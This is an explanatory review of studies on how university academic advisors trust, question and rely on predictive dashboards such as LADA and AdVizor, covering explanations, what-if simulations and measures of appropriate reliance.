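At the European university, six professional advisors and six PhD students with no advising experience took part. At the Latin American university, eight professors who advise students and six bachelor's students took part. Everyone worked on the anonymised records of three real students who had finished their first year. One was doing well, one was having trouble in some courses, and one had failed many.

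Participants planned the next semester for these students with their university's usual tools and with LADA, in varying order. The European tools were a set of documents, an internal website and a chart of how earlier students with similar results had fared. The Latin American university had an advising website with statistics on each student's progress. Before using LADA, participants watched a short video and practised for five minutes. They thought aloud as they worked, and the whole session took about an hour.

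The table shows median answers on a scale from 1 to 5, except for usability, which is a mean score out of 100.

| | European advisors | European PhD students | Latin American professors | Latin American students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence with the old tools | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Confidence with LADA | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| LADA made my decision more accurate | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| LADA made my decision quicker | 1.5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
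| I would use it in advising sessions | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| I would use it as my only tool | 1.5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| The quality light influenced my decision | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| The quality light is important | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Usability | 70 | 72.5 | 56.25 | 71.25 |

The European advisors were more confident with their old tools, while the PhD students were more confident with LADA. Since the old tools made no predictions, this question must have measured participants' confidence in their own conclusions, which isn't quite the same as trust in the model. The team reports no significance test for the difference.

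The answers about accuracy are more direct evidence of distrust. The median among the six European advisors was 1.5, which means that three chose 1 and a fourth chose 2. At least four of the six therefore disagreed that LADA had made their decisions more accurate.

At both universities, the experienced group was less impressed by LADA's speed and less willing to use it as their only tool. These differences were among five that were statistically significant in 20 comparisons (ten questions at each university), when chance alone would produce about one.

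### Using a prediction without trusting it

The experienced participants at both universities considered more alternative plans with LADA, a median of 2 compared with 1 without it. For the student who had failed many courses, the medians were 3 in Europe and 2.5 in Latin America. The European advisors therefore used LADA a good deal, even though most of them didn't think it improved their decisions.

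Advisors who try more alternative plans don't necessarily trust the model more. Trying another plan is easy when one click changes the courses and the colour, and an advisor may do it to test whether the model behaves sensibly. Some participants wanted to know why the prediction for the weakest student was so low. The study didn't measure whether the final plans were better, so the extra exploration is only a possible benefit.

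The European advisors usually worked out a plan while reading the student's record, chose the courses, and only then looked at the prediction. One of them distrusted all models made by other people. "For me this is magic", the advisor said, adding that a scientist needs to understand a model before using it.

The PhD students, by contrast, added courses one at a time, checked the prediction often and tried to get it as high as possible. Aiming for the highest prediction can lead to poor advice even when the prediction is correct, because the simplest way to raise it is to take fewer courses. The advisors wanted each student to finish the degree in three years, which required enough credits every semester. An advisor with that aim has good reason to overrule an orange light even if they believe the 33% prediction behind it.

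Experience also affects how advisors use dashboards that make no predictions. With KU Leuven's LISSA, experienced advisors glanced at the screen when they needed it, while inexperienced ones followed it through the whole session. In *Impressions and Strategies of Academic Advisors* (2023), Méndez and colleagues gave advisors a tool that predicts grades and found that they tended to stick to their usual strategies. Experienced advisors may therefore be less enthusiastic about LADA partly because they already have a method that works for them.

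### Why the two universities differed

The professors in Latin America also asked to see how the algorithm worked, but their confidence didn't suffer. An advisor can evidently want to see more of a model and still trust it enough to use it.

One plausible reason for the difference is that the European advisors advise students for a living and know the first-year courses in detail, so they have a strong judgement of their own to compare with the model's. A professor who advises 20 or 30 students in short sessions, alongside teaching and research, may have more use for a second opinion.

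The tools advisors were used to may also matter. The professors already advised from a website, so LADA was a new version of something familiar. The European advising service still did much of this work by hand. Its staff had compiled their own chart of earlier students' progress, so they knew where its numbers came from, which fits the complaint about other people's models.

Usability doesn't explain the difference in trust between the two groups. The professors trusted LADA even though they gave it 56.25 for usability, well below the European advisors' 70. They might have trusted it more if it had been easier to use.

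Local culture could also have played a part, for example if advisors at one university were more reluctant to criticise a tool with the researcher in the room, but the study did not measure this. The predictions may also have been better at one university than the other, since each used its own records, and the difference in trust would then have been justified. With six advisors at one site and eight at the other, one or two unusually sceptical people could account for much of the gap.

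The study also can't show how much of the European advisors' distrust came from opacity. When they moved from the old tools to LADA, they got a prediction, a new interface, charts of students' skills and a comparison with classmates all at once. To isolate opacity, the team would have needed to show some participants the same prediction in the same interface with its reasoning visible, and no group saw such a version. The "magic" remark is good evidence that opacity mattered to one advisor, but it can't show what the other five would have done with a transparent model.

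### Why the quality light was not enough

The European advisors thought the quality light was important (a median of 4) but said it hardly influenced their decisions (1.5). Gutiérrez and colleagues concluded that such an indicator is not enough for experts, who want to understand the reasoning behind a prediction. They began work on a display of the clusters.

The light shows how well the predictions have matched past results. It doesn't show why this student got an orange light, so it can't settle the doubts an experienced advisor is likely to have. Suppose the student failed three courses during an illness and has since recovered. The advisor wants to know whether the model has compared the student with others who failed for different reasons, and can't learn that from a rating of "good". An advisor who distrusts the model also has little reason to trust a rating from the same software.

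The Brier score also tends to be worse for students whose results are harder to predict, even when the model's percentages are exactly right. In that case the expected score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance, which gives 0.16 at 80% and a worse 0.25 at 50%. If the software calculates the score over similar cases, the light will therefore tend to look worse for students with a predicted chance near 50%, who are often the ones an advisor most wants help with.

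The professors in Latin America said the light did influence them (a median of 4). One participant there described swapping a course after noticing the quality was low. But a low rating means only that the prediction is unreliable, so the plan may still be good. Using the same colours for both lights probably made this mistake easier, since red could mean either a hard semester or a weak prediction.

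### Stale data and missing context

In interviews about their work tools, advisors complain at least as much about the data as about the algorithm. For *Technological barriers and incentives to learning analytics adoption in higher education*, Klein, Lester and colleagues (2019) spoke to 24 advisors and eight faculty members at a large American public university in the summer of 2015. Most took part in focus groups, and five demonstrated how they used their tools in a typical session.

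By far the most common complaint was that the university's systems didn't work together. Advisors often had 15 minutes for an appointment and needed several programs, each with its own login. The data updated only once a day, so if a student changed courses in the morning, the advisor could still see the old record that afternoon. One advisor spent about two hours correcting a list that the software had produced. Another recommended four courses to a student at orientation and later learned that the student had already taken three of them.

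Errors like these can also damage trust in a prediction. An advisor can check a course list against what the student says, but can't check a risk score that way. If the list is wrong, the advisor can reasonably suspect that the score used the same bad data. A model that displayed its inputs would let the advisor spot the error, though someone would still have to fix the data.

The people Klein and colleagues interviewed also wanted to know how the algorithms reached their results. One faculty member called predictive analytics dangerous because of the "weird data pieces" involved. The interviewees were more comfortable with information they could act on directly, such as current coursework, transcripts and degree plans.

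Advisors also distrust scores because the model leaves out relevant information. The Canadian study *This is not a data problem* (2024) argues that an early-alert score reduces a student's potential to a single value and loses important context. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes advisors following up with students who had missed an appointment or never booked one. A model built on limited administrative records can overlook this warning sign.

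A list of flagged students can also leave out somebody who needs help. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on early-warning systems that colleges buy from vendors, illustrates this with an advisor who has a list of 40 students. The model has flagged one of them largely because of her postcode and funding and because she is the first in her family to attend college. It rates an international student as likely to succeed because earlier international students finished at high rates, so he isn't on the list. A transparent model would show the advisor the factors behind both scores, but not how either student was doing this week.

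### Professional values and the fear of labelling

Some advisors object to scoring students at all. For *Advising the whole student*, Jones (2018) interviewed 14 professional advisors at an American public university. Each was responsible for about 300 students who were trying to get into a selective programme. One of their tools, which Jones calls Forecast, rated each student's risk of not graduating in the chosen programme as low, moderate or high. Its proprietary model used credits, course results, school performance and test scores.

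None of the 14 advisors used the predictions strategically. They found it easier and more effective to read the transcript, talk to the student and rely on experience. Some didn't know when the system had last updated its data, and one felt he was "interpreting the interpretations" because he couldn't tell where the numbers came from or whether the statistics were sound. Better documentation might have answered some of these complaints about opacity.

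The advisors' other objections were about the purpose of advising. Nearly all of them wanted to know the "whole student", including work, money and family, and thought they could do so only by building a relationship. Many of their students worked around 40 hours a week on top of a full course load, and the advisors felt that scoring such students meant treating them "like a number". They also saw their first duty as to the student, not the university, whose funding depended partly on graduation rates. Seeing a tool's formula won't necessarily reassure an advisor who suspects that the tool serves the university's targets.

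The same advisors objected to a second tool, Degree Tracker, which made no predictions. It laid out a fixed sequence of courses for each degree that anyone could read. They disliked it because few students could follow the sequence exactly, and because it made those who took a different route feel they were failing. So their dislike of Forecast can't come entirely from its being a black box.

Most of them also feared that predictions could be self-fulfilling. One didn't want "a predetermined notion about a student I've never met". Another worried that students would read a red flag as an F, while others thought a green one might persuade students that they had nothing left to improve. Fairness was also a concern, since busy advisors might neglect high-risk students because helping them takes more time. Advisors in the study by Klein and colleagues had similar worries. They didn't want to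 be a "dream destroyer", and they feared that predictions might steer under-represented students out of college early.

These interviews show that advisors worry about self-fulfilling predictions, but not how often such predictions harm students. A transcript full of failed courses can also give an advisor a low opinion of a student before they meet, and the advisors Jones interviewed relied on transcripts. One faculty member in the other study even thought that data on the whole class would make her less likely to single out one student as a troublemaker.

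The research organisation MDRC found that advisors at three American colleges struggled with how to discuss risk data with students. In CAPIRE, Paz keeps the archetype labels from students and has advisors offer support with a specific problem, such as mathematics. This may spare students from seeing a discouraging label, but they also can't challenge it.

Other advisors doubt that anyone can predict what students will do. Kurt Xyst, a lead advisor at the University of Washington, asked why predictions about students should be any less wrong than economists' forecasts, which often fail. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a university can test its model on thousands of past students, and even the simplest of the Virginia models correctly predicted whether a student would graduate in 82% of cases. His scepticism is more reasonable about a single student, because a model can be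 right about most of a caseload and still give an advisor no way of knowing whether it is right about that student.

Experience with these tools doesn't necessarily reduce doubts about them. Klempin and colleagues found that staff at colleges that had used predictive analytics for some time reported more concerns than staff at colleges still planning or introducing it. These were different colleges, so the difference may not be due to experience, but the finding doesn't support the idea that advisors will trust a model more once they get used to it.

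Pressure from managers can hide such doubts. In the first year of Forecast, administrators received reports on who was using it and reprimanded advisors who weren't. Some advisors responded by logging in and clicking around to look busy, so login counts would have overstated their trust in the model.

### When accuracy is not enough

An advisor may also want to handle a case personally even if the software gets it right. *AdvisorX* (Jiang, Haroon and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that drafts replies to students' questions for an advisor to review. Eight advisors in a graduate computer science programme at an American university judged its drafts and rated how willing they would be to let it handle each question.

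The advisors' average willingness was 4.12 out of 5 for a question that the university's documents answered directly, but 2.88 for a student in danger of failing a course. Most of the advisors considered the draft for this student accurate too, but they wanted to reply themselves because the situation was urgent and complicated and the student needed a person to talk to. Accuracy may still have contributed to the drop, since they rated this draft somewhat less accurate than the first.

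Drafting a reply is a different task from estimating a risk, and having eight advisors review invented questions can't show how other advisors would behave. Advisors may also accept a risk score more readily than a drafted reply to a student in trouble, because the score leaves the conversation to them.

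## Do explanations and simulations change how advisors interpret a prediction?

Some advisors who tried LADA asked to see how it reached its percentages. Other research teams have given advisors either an explanation of the prediction or a what-if simulation, in which the advisor changes a feature and sees how the prediction changes.

Explanations and simulations can each affect an advisor in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a dashboard marks an applicant to an engineering degree as at risk. The advisor may come to understand the prediction, for example that it is mostly due to weak school mathematics. The advisor may question the model, for example after finding that the predicted risk rises with the applicant's motivation. Or the advisor may question their own view, such as an assumption that chemistry grades are irrelevant to success in engineering. This last effect, reflection,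 is the hardest to observe because an advisor can reflect silently or claim to have reflected without doing so.

### A neural network for students who have not started yet

In 2021 Hanne Scheers and Tinne De Laet of KU Leuven tested an explanation and a simulation together in dashboards for advising aspiring engineering science students. These students are about to choose or start the first year of the programme, so they have no university grades. De Laet describes the work in a chapter of *Practicable Learning Analytics* (Viberg and Grönlund, 2023).

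The model is a neural network that predicts the share of credits a student will pass in the first semester. It sorts students into three categories.

| Predicted class | Credits passed in the first semester |
|---|---|
| No risk | 75% or more |
| Moderate risk | 40% to just under 75% |
| At risk | Under 40%, or the student drops out |

The inputs include the student's hours of mathematics at school, their grades in mathematics, physics and chemistry, their level of effort and their preference for working under pressure. The rest come from a standard questionnaire about study habits, which covers motivation, time management, concentration, anxiety and test strategies. Flemish schools don't pass pupils' records on to universities, so the students presumably supplied their own grades too. This gives an advisor an unusual reason to doubt a prediction, since an applicant may have overrated their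 concentration, which the network can't detect.

The model was about 75–80% accurate. Its F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, was around 70% for the no-risk and at-risk classes. If precision and recall were both 70%, three in ten of the students labelled "at risk" would not be at risk. An advisor who disagrees with the model will therefore quite often be right, and changing their mind to match it will not always improve their judgment.

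Scheers and De Laet designed two dashboards, each with a prediction, an explanation and a simulation. In the one shown in De Laet's chapter, a box at the top gives the probability of each class. Below it, a slice for each feature shows the student's level. The slice has the colour of the class that the feature pushes the prediction towards, and a stronger colour means a larger influence. The colours come from LIME, which approximates the network for inputs close to the student's. When the advisor clicks a feature's plus or minus button, the software recalculates the prediction and the colours.

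The buttons can reveal things that the colours can't. A hypothetical applicant has a 60% chance of being at risk, and the advisor tries some changes:

| Simulated change | Chance of being at risk |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Better time management | 55% |
| Better mathematics grade | 50% |
| Both | 25% |

The two changes lower the risk by 5 and 10 percentage points separately, but by 35 together. LIME's colours and SHAP's bars would not show this interaction. The simulation also runs the network itself, so 25% is exactly what the model predicts for such a record.

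Like a counterfactual, the simulation describes only the model, and clicking the minus button beside "anxiety" is much easier than becoming less anxious.

### When the advisor and the model disagree

Thirteen people tested the two dashboards. De Laet, whose account pools this study with a related one, describes the participants as academic advisors who evaluated the dashboards as tools to prepare for a conversation with a student or to use during one.

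The explanations helped the advisors understand why the network had put a student in a particular class. With the simulation, they could also compare the network with their own ideas about what makes students pass or fail. They changed a feature and checked whether the prediction moved as they expected. Sometimes it didn't, and they found the model's behaviour counter-intuitive.

Such mismatches led advisors to question their own mental models or look for a plausible explanation, and affected how much they trusted the algorithm. For example, an advisor might raise an applicant's effort level and see the predicted risk rise too. The advisor might then think that pupils who already work as hard as they can at school cannot work any harder on a more difficult course. That could be a real insight, and the advisor might ask the next applicant about it. It could also be a rationalization of a chance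 pattern that the network learned from a few students, and the advisor could not tell which from the screen.

De Laet also cites the study for a stronger claim, that advisors will not trust or use a model if they can't match its predictions with their mental models. A study of thirteen people can't establish that as a general rule, and the claim fits poorly with the finding that some advisors challenged their own views. If it were generally true, explanations would mainly help advisors reject models whose predictions conflict with their views, and advisors would learn little from the models they accepted. De Laet doesn't report how many advisors reacted in each way, or how their trust changed. She also reports no comparison with advisors who saw only the prediction, and a risk score alone can also make an advisor reconsider.

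The study is therefore good evidence that a simulation can prompt an advisor to question both the model and their own view, but not that it usually does. The advisors also worried about information overload. A prediction, a dozen coloured features and a set of buttons are a lot to take in during a short meeting, so the simulation may be more useful before the meeting.

LISSA, KU Leuven's main advising dashboard, does not include a predictive model. It is now available across the university to advisors who complete compulsory training, and De Laet considers the absence of predictions one of the main reasons for its success. She thinks explanations make predictive models more usable in advising but are unlikely to be enough to get advisors to adopt them.

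### Bars or rules

In a related study, *Do student advisors prefer explanations using local linear approximations (LIME) or rules*, Huysmans and De Laet (2021) compared two styles of explanation by showing student advisors LIME charts and explanations from LORE (local rule-based explanations). The black-box model was a set of gradient-boosted trees that predicted whether an applicant's average would be above 8.5 out of 20.

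LORE produces an if-then rule that applies to the student, and counterfactuals. In one example, the model predicts that an applicant is not at risk because of school mathematics grades above 90%, chemistry grades of 80–90% and a high score for goal strategies. The prediction would change to "at risk" if the chemistry grades were 60–70% or the score for goal strategies were low.

The advisors preferred LIME to LORE because it gave them more nuanced information. This is understandable, since LORE's rule includes only three features and advisors have to guess about the others. But LORE's statements are easier to dispute. An advisor who remembers plenty of good engineers with 65% in school chemistry can immediately object to the counterfactual. A LIME bar showing that chemistry contributed to the prediction is harder to contradict, because it doesn't show what a different grade would have done.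 The format advisors like best could therefore be worse at prompting them to question the model, though this result concerns preference and doesn't show which format exposed more mistakes.

### Many possible semesters

In AdVizor, the dashboard from Ontario Tech, the advisor enters a student number and next semester's courses. A random forest then estimates the student's chance of staying at the university for each of many simulated sets of grades. The dashboard shows this range of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction, but it doesn't explain how the forest works.

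Each set of grades appears as a dot on a line from "Withdraw" to "Success", coloured by the semester's grade average. Weagant and colleagues put no pass mark on the line because they wanted advisors to draw their own conclusions and thought a definite result might discourage students. When the advisor selects a group of dots, bar charts show those dots' grades in each course.

The designers illustrate this with Holly, an invented software engineering student whose average fell from 2.88 in her first semester to 1.67 in her second. All the dots for her four required courses are in the right half of the line, so the plan looks safe. In mathematics, the rightmost dots contain no Ds or Fs, while the leftmost contain many Fs. Her advisor concludes that she should concentrate on mathematics.

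Holly had already done badly in both calculus courses, so an experienced advisor would probably have said the same after reading her transcript. The display gives a reason to put mathematics ahead of her other weak subjects. It also offers some encouragement by showing Holly that she could get a few poor grades and still be likely to stay.

The spread of the dots is easy to misread because it represents uncertainty about Holly's grades, not about the forest. If the forest has learned something false about a course, the error will affect every dot, and a tight cluster near "Success" will look just as convincing as it would if the forest were right.

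### Four advisors and ten mock sessions

Four advisors, each with at least five years' experience, tried AdVizor in ten mock sessions. Students from the advisors' own faculties played invented students, each with a transcript, a list of courses and a short personal history. Weagant and colleagues recruited the advisors through professional contacts and acknowledge that these advisors were fairly open to predictive models.

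| Advisor | Sessions | Showed the student the screen | Said it changed their advising |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, engineering | 2 | No | No |
| B, science | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| C, science | 3 | No | Yes |
| D, energy and nuclear science | 2 | No | No |

The advisors first had trouble reading the display. Despite a tutorial of 10 to 20 minutes, they needed a researcher's help near the start of six of the ten sessions. Since there were only four advisors, at least two of those six were repeat sessions. The advisors said they would have liked a refresher before each session. After the early help, they managed mostly on their own, and the tool didn't stop the conversation. Talking took up 87% of the time, and silence or help from the researcher took up the other 13%.

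Advisors B and C, who said the tool had changed their advising, each had three sessions, while A and D had two. Practice may therefore explain part of the difference. B and C also both work in the science faculty, where students may have more freedom to choose courses than engineering students do, which would make a planning tool more useful.

Advisor B's work with one student shows how an advisor's interpretation of a prediction could change. The student had a low average and wanted to take five courses. B first simulated four, and most of the dots moved towards "Success". With all five, a few dots spread to the left, and B warned that one bad semester could put the student on probation. B then tried other combinations and settled on one in which every dot was on the right and few of them required high grades.

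B clearly used the model to compare plans. B also asked whether this student could realistically earn the grades, so B wasn't just maximising the prediction. But B had suggested a lighter load before seeing any dots. The tool helped B decide which courses to keep, and gave B little reason to reconsider whether a lighter load was right for this student.

### Is confirmation a form of reflection?

Three of the four advisors said that AdVizor confirmed their own conclusions and made their advice more credible. They felt more confident speaking to students, though they still relied on their experience. Weagant and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it can be one, since a nervous student may accept a lighter timetable more easily when the advisor has data to support it.

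Confirmation involves reflection only if the advisor would have taken a different answer seriously. It is also useful evidence only if the tool would probably have disagreed with bad advice. Suppose an advisor's plans are right 80% of the time, and the tool agrees with 90% of the right plans but also with 70% of the wrong ones. When it agrees, the chance that the plan is right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = 84\%$$

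The tool's agreement raises the chance that the advisor's plan is right from 80% to 84%, though the advisor may well feel much surer than that. Its disagreement lowers the chance to 57%, so an advisor would learn far more from the tool's occasional disagreement than from its frequent agreement. If the tool agreed with only 20% of wrong plans, its agreement would raise the chance to 95%.

The AdVizor trial doesn't show how often the tool's predictions would support bad advice. The students were invented, so nobody could check later whether the predictions or the plans were right. If taking fewer courses nearly always improves the predicted result, the predictions will support almost any recommendation of a lighter load, even for a student who could have managed five courses.

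The advisors wanted a better way to compare plans. After changing a course, they had to wait for a new chart and compare it with the old one from memory. Seeing two plans side by side would make it easier to notice that a favourite plan was the weaker one.

### Teachers who chose a false explanation

An advisor can also see a wrong explanation as confirmation. In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) followed up their earlier finding that LIME and SHAP give different reasons for the same prediction. They interviewed 26 university educators in science and technology, mostly professors and lecturers, to find out which reasons the educators would believe. The first five interviews were pilots, so the analysis covers the other 21.

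Each educator imagined teaching a course and heard about a similar one taught by a colleague. For both courses, they first ranked the features they thought best distinguished students who pass from students who fail, such as time spent on videos or the number of quiz problems attempted. They then saw three unnamed charts explaining which features influenced a neural network's predictions, and chose the one they agreed with most. Two of the charts came from LIME and SHAP. The researchers made the third deliberately wrong by taking a counterfactual explanation and switching features that indicated passing to indicate failing. The educators were told that all three came from state-of-the-art methods.

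Converted from percentages to numbers of people, the choices were:

| Course | SHAP | LIME | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, taught partly in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The educators chose the false explanation 12 times out of 42, compared with about 14 if they had chosen at random. They were barely better than chance at avoiding it, even though they taught subjects like these. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that experienced people can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't inform them.

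Only three of the 21 educators chose the same explanation method for both courses. Swamy and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but the methods had no names and their order changed, so the educators could not deliberately stick with one and could judge only whether each chart looked right. Nine of 11 educators picked LIME for geomatics, and none of the same 11 picked it for numerical analysis.

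The researchers suggest that educators trusted whichever explanation matched what they already believed, which would mean the charts prompted very little reflection. This is plausible, but the results don't establish it. The features the educators had ranked beforehand agreed with their chosen explanation in only about 26% of cases, and this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same features agreed with the explanations they rejected. A rate of 10% for the rejected explanations would mean that prior belief mattered a lot, while a rate of 26% would mean that it didn't matter at all.

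The educators also had trouble understanding the charts. A chart could show that time spent on videos was important for students who pass, but not whether more time was good or bad. Many educators asked for more detail, including students' backgrounds and prior knowledge.

Even so, 18 of the 21 thought of at least one way to improve a course. They found the summary of how the important features differed between the two courses fairly believable, rating it about 4 out of 5 on average. For numerical analysis and geomatics, five of 11 suggested spreading problems differently through the course, and four suggested shorter videos. Some thought students were taking longer to answer quizzes correctly towards the end because the questions got harder too suddenly, and proposed starting with easier ones.

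These ideas are sensible, but many teachers could have suggested shorter videos without a neural network. The suggestions don't show that the explanations were correct or that they changed any educator's mind. The educators were also redesigning courses, not advising students. A course change affects every student, and the teacher can reverse it the following year. An advisor who picks the wrong reason for a prediction may send one student to the wrong kind of help.

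### Being corrected in front of a student

When advisors question their own view during a meeting, the student sees it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested whether this lowers students' opinion of the advisor. The 157 participants, recruited online, played the student in a simulated chat about next semester's courses and then rated the advisor. No real advisors took part, and the study's AI checked whether a course choice was valid but made no prediction about the student.

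In half of the six versions, the student picked a course that wasn't allowed and the advisor didn't notice at first. In one of these, the advisor found the mistake by checking a rule book. In another, the advisor asked an AI assistant to check the plan, and it flagged the course. In the third, the assistant monitored the chat and flagged the course automatically. The other three versions had the same arrangements but no mistake. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

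Participants gave the advisor lower ratings for expertise, integrity and benevolence if there had been a mistake, and the effect was largest for expertise. They were also less willing to use the same advisor again, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Who checked the plan | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | −1.97 |
| AI, when the advisor asked | 6.10 | 4.89 | −1.21 |
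| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | −0.61 |

The smaller drops with AI could easily be due to chance, since each version had only 22 to 29 participants and Kim and colleagues found no significant evidence that the type of checking changed the effect of a mistake. Participants trusted the assistant about equally whether or not it had caught an error. They had little to judge it by, because it was right every time and never showed its reasoning.

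In the AdVizor sessions, three of the four advisors kept the screen to themselves. Weagant and colleagues don't say why, but an advisor might reasonably think it safer to consult a model in private. Checking it before the meeting would let the advisor discover a disagreement and think about it without being embarrassed in front of the student. But the student would never see the prediction, and so couldn't point out that, say, the grades behind it came from a term of illness.

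The experiment can't show that the correction itself did any harm, because no version left the mistake uncorrected. The lower ratings may be entirely due to the advisor's error. Students may also judge an advisor differently for changing their mind about a student's workload after trying a simulation, since that doesn't necessarily mean the advisor made a mistake, whereas suggesting a course that breaks the rules clearly is one.

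## Does more trust lead to better judgement?

Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following a model's correct predictions and rejecting its incorrect ones. They measure it separately from trust, because people who trust a model more may follow its incorrect predictions more often as well as its correct ones.

None of the experiments below used university advisors. Most used students or paid online participants, but in several the participants predicted whether a student would pass or drop out, which is close to what an advisor does with a risk score.

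### Measuring appropriate reliance

Suppose an advisor judges whether each of 100 students will stay or leave, then sees the model's predictions and can change their mind. The advisor's first judgement is correct for 70 students and the model's prediction for 80. They agree on 70 students and are both correct for 60 of those. They disagree on the other 30, of whom the model gets 20 right and the advisor 10. The advisor's final accuracy depends on how they handle those 30 disagreements.

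| Advisor | Follows the model when it is right (of 20) | Follows the model when it is wrong (of 10) | Students judged correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Sceptical | 10 | 3 | 77 |
| Trusting | 16 | 9 | 77 |
| Always switches | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Discerning | 14 | 2 | 82 |

The trusting advisor switches 25 times and the sceptical one 13 times, yet both end up with 77. An advisor who always switches gets exactly the model's own accuracy, in which case the university didn't need the advisor's judgement. To beat the model, an advisor has to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. The discerning advisor overrules it 14 times and is right 8 times. (This counts all errors equally, though missing a student who leaves may be worse than making an unnecessary phone call.)

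Many experiments now use two measures that cover only the disagreements:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{switches to correct advice}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the advice right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{correct judgements kept}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the advice wrong}}$$

The sceptical advisor follows correct advice 50% of the time and rejects wrong advice 70% of the time. The figures are 80% and 10% for the trusting advisor, and 70% and 80% for the discerning one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two measures by dividing the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice. This gives 1.7 for the sceptical advisor, 0.9 for the trusting one and 3.5 for the discerning one. A ratio of 1 means the person can't tell good advice from bad. But the ratio can also be high for people who rarely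 follow advice. Someone who changes their judgement only once, to follow correct advice, has an infinite ratio but gets only 71 students right.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured this kind of behaviour. Sixteen of them reported the accuracy of final decisions, which can't distinguish the sceptical advisor from the trusting one. Many also had participants rate their trust or confidence, but Raees and Papangelis concluded that these ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on a model appropriately.

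### Familiar and unfamiliar features

Tang and Bosch (2025), in *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance*, tested whether people rely more on a prediction when its features make sense to them. They recruited 179 US college students through the online platform Prolific. They paid each student $5 and gave the most accurate tenth another $2.

Participants read a short table of features describing a student and guessed whether that student had passed. They then saw a random forest's prediction and guessed again three times: with basic information about the model, with the importance of each feature, and with SHAP charts. The features came from three sources:

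- Experts designed some, such as the number of tests on which the student scored above the class average.
- Featuretools, a program that combines columns of a database automatically, generated others, such as the highest running count of assignments submitted.
- TSFRESH, a program that calculates statistics from sequences of events, generated the rest. One described how closely the student's average mouse clicks over recent actions followed a straight line.

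Participants saw plain-English descriptions of all the features, so odd variable names can't explain the results. The forests were all 70–75% accurate.

| | Expert | Featuretools | TSFRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median initial trust (1–5) | 3.52 | about 3.0 | about 3.0 |
| Correct decisions | 8.71 | 7.89 | 6.77 |
| Incorrect predictions accepted | 2.41 | 2.34 | 1.81 |
| Correct predictions rejected | 0.88 | 1.76 | 3.42 |
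| Initial disagreements that ended in a switch | 14.1% | 22.4% | 17.6% |
| Median decision time | 31.8 s | 23.3 s | 25.1 s |

Participants trusted the expert features more from the start, and the gap did not change significantly as they used the model. They also made more correct decisions with the expert features, but they accepted significantly more incorrect predictions than with TSFRESH features. Expert features and Featuretools barely differed on this measure, so the over-reliance result is mainly a contrast with TSFRESH. With TSFRESH features, participants instead rejected many correct predictions.

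The paper gives these counts as out of 36 rounds, of which 9 had incorrect predictions. But the three kinds of decision add up to 12 for each type of feature, so the 36 rounds presumably cover all three types. If the errors were evenly spread, each type had 9 correct predictions and 3 incorrect ones, which allows a rough estimate of how often participants went along with each:

| | Agreed with correct predictions | Agreed with incorrect predictions |
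|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 80% |
| Featuretools | 80% | 78% |
| TSFRESH | 62% | 60% |

By this estimate, participants could barely tell correct predictions from incorrect ones with either kind of automatic feature, and did only slightly better with expert features. Even with expert features, they were right 73% of the time, but they would have been right 75% of the time by accepting every prediction. Most of the benefit of familiar features therefore came from participants agreeing more often with a model that was usually right.

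"Over-reliance" may also be too strong a word for some of this agreement. With expert features, participants switched in only 14% of the cases where they had first disagreed with the model, the lowest rate of the three, so most of their agreement must have existed before they saw the prediction. If a student scored above average on most tests but failed the course, a person and a random forest could both easily predict a pass from the same table, and the person would be wrong without having relied on the model. This is still a problem for advising, because an advisor who reads only the features the model uses is likely to miss the same students.

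Participants also took longest with the expert features, so rushing alone doesn't explain why they accepted more wrong predictions. The paper doesn't separate the results by the amount of explanation, so it can't show whether the SHAP charts made any difference.

### Explanations of dropout predictions

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) used a task even closer to advising. Each of 283 online participants read 15 records of Portuguese university students, with grades, credits, family background and unpaid debts. They had to predict whether each student would graduate or drop out, so that the university could offer extra support to those who needed it most. None reported a job that made them an expert in student support, though 108 were students themselves.

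Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The suggestions were right for 11 of the 15 students, or 73%. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choices to 72.3% on their final choices. The AI helped them, but they did no better than if they had always followed its suggestions.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but still rejected about half of the suggestions that would have corrected a mistake.

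Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw which features mattered, shown as coloured highlights in the student's record, a bar chart or text. Compared with no explanation, the text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 21.7) and the bar chart by 4.9 (1.2 to 20.7). The highlights had no clear effect.

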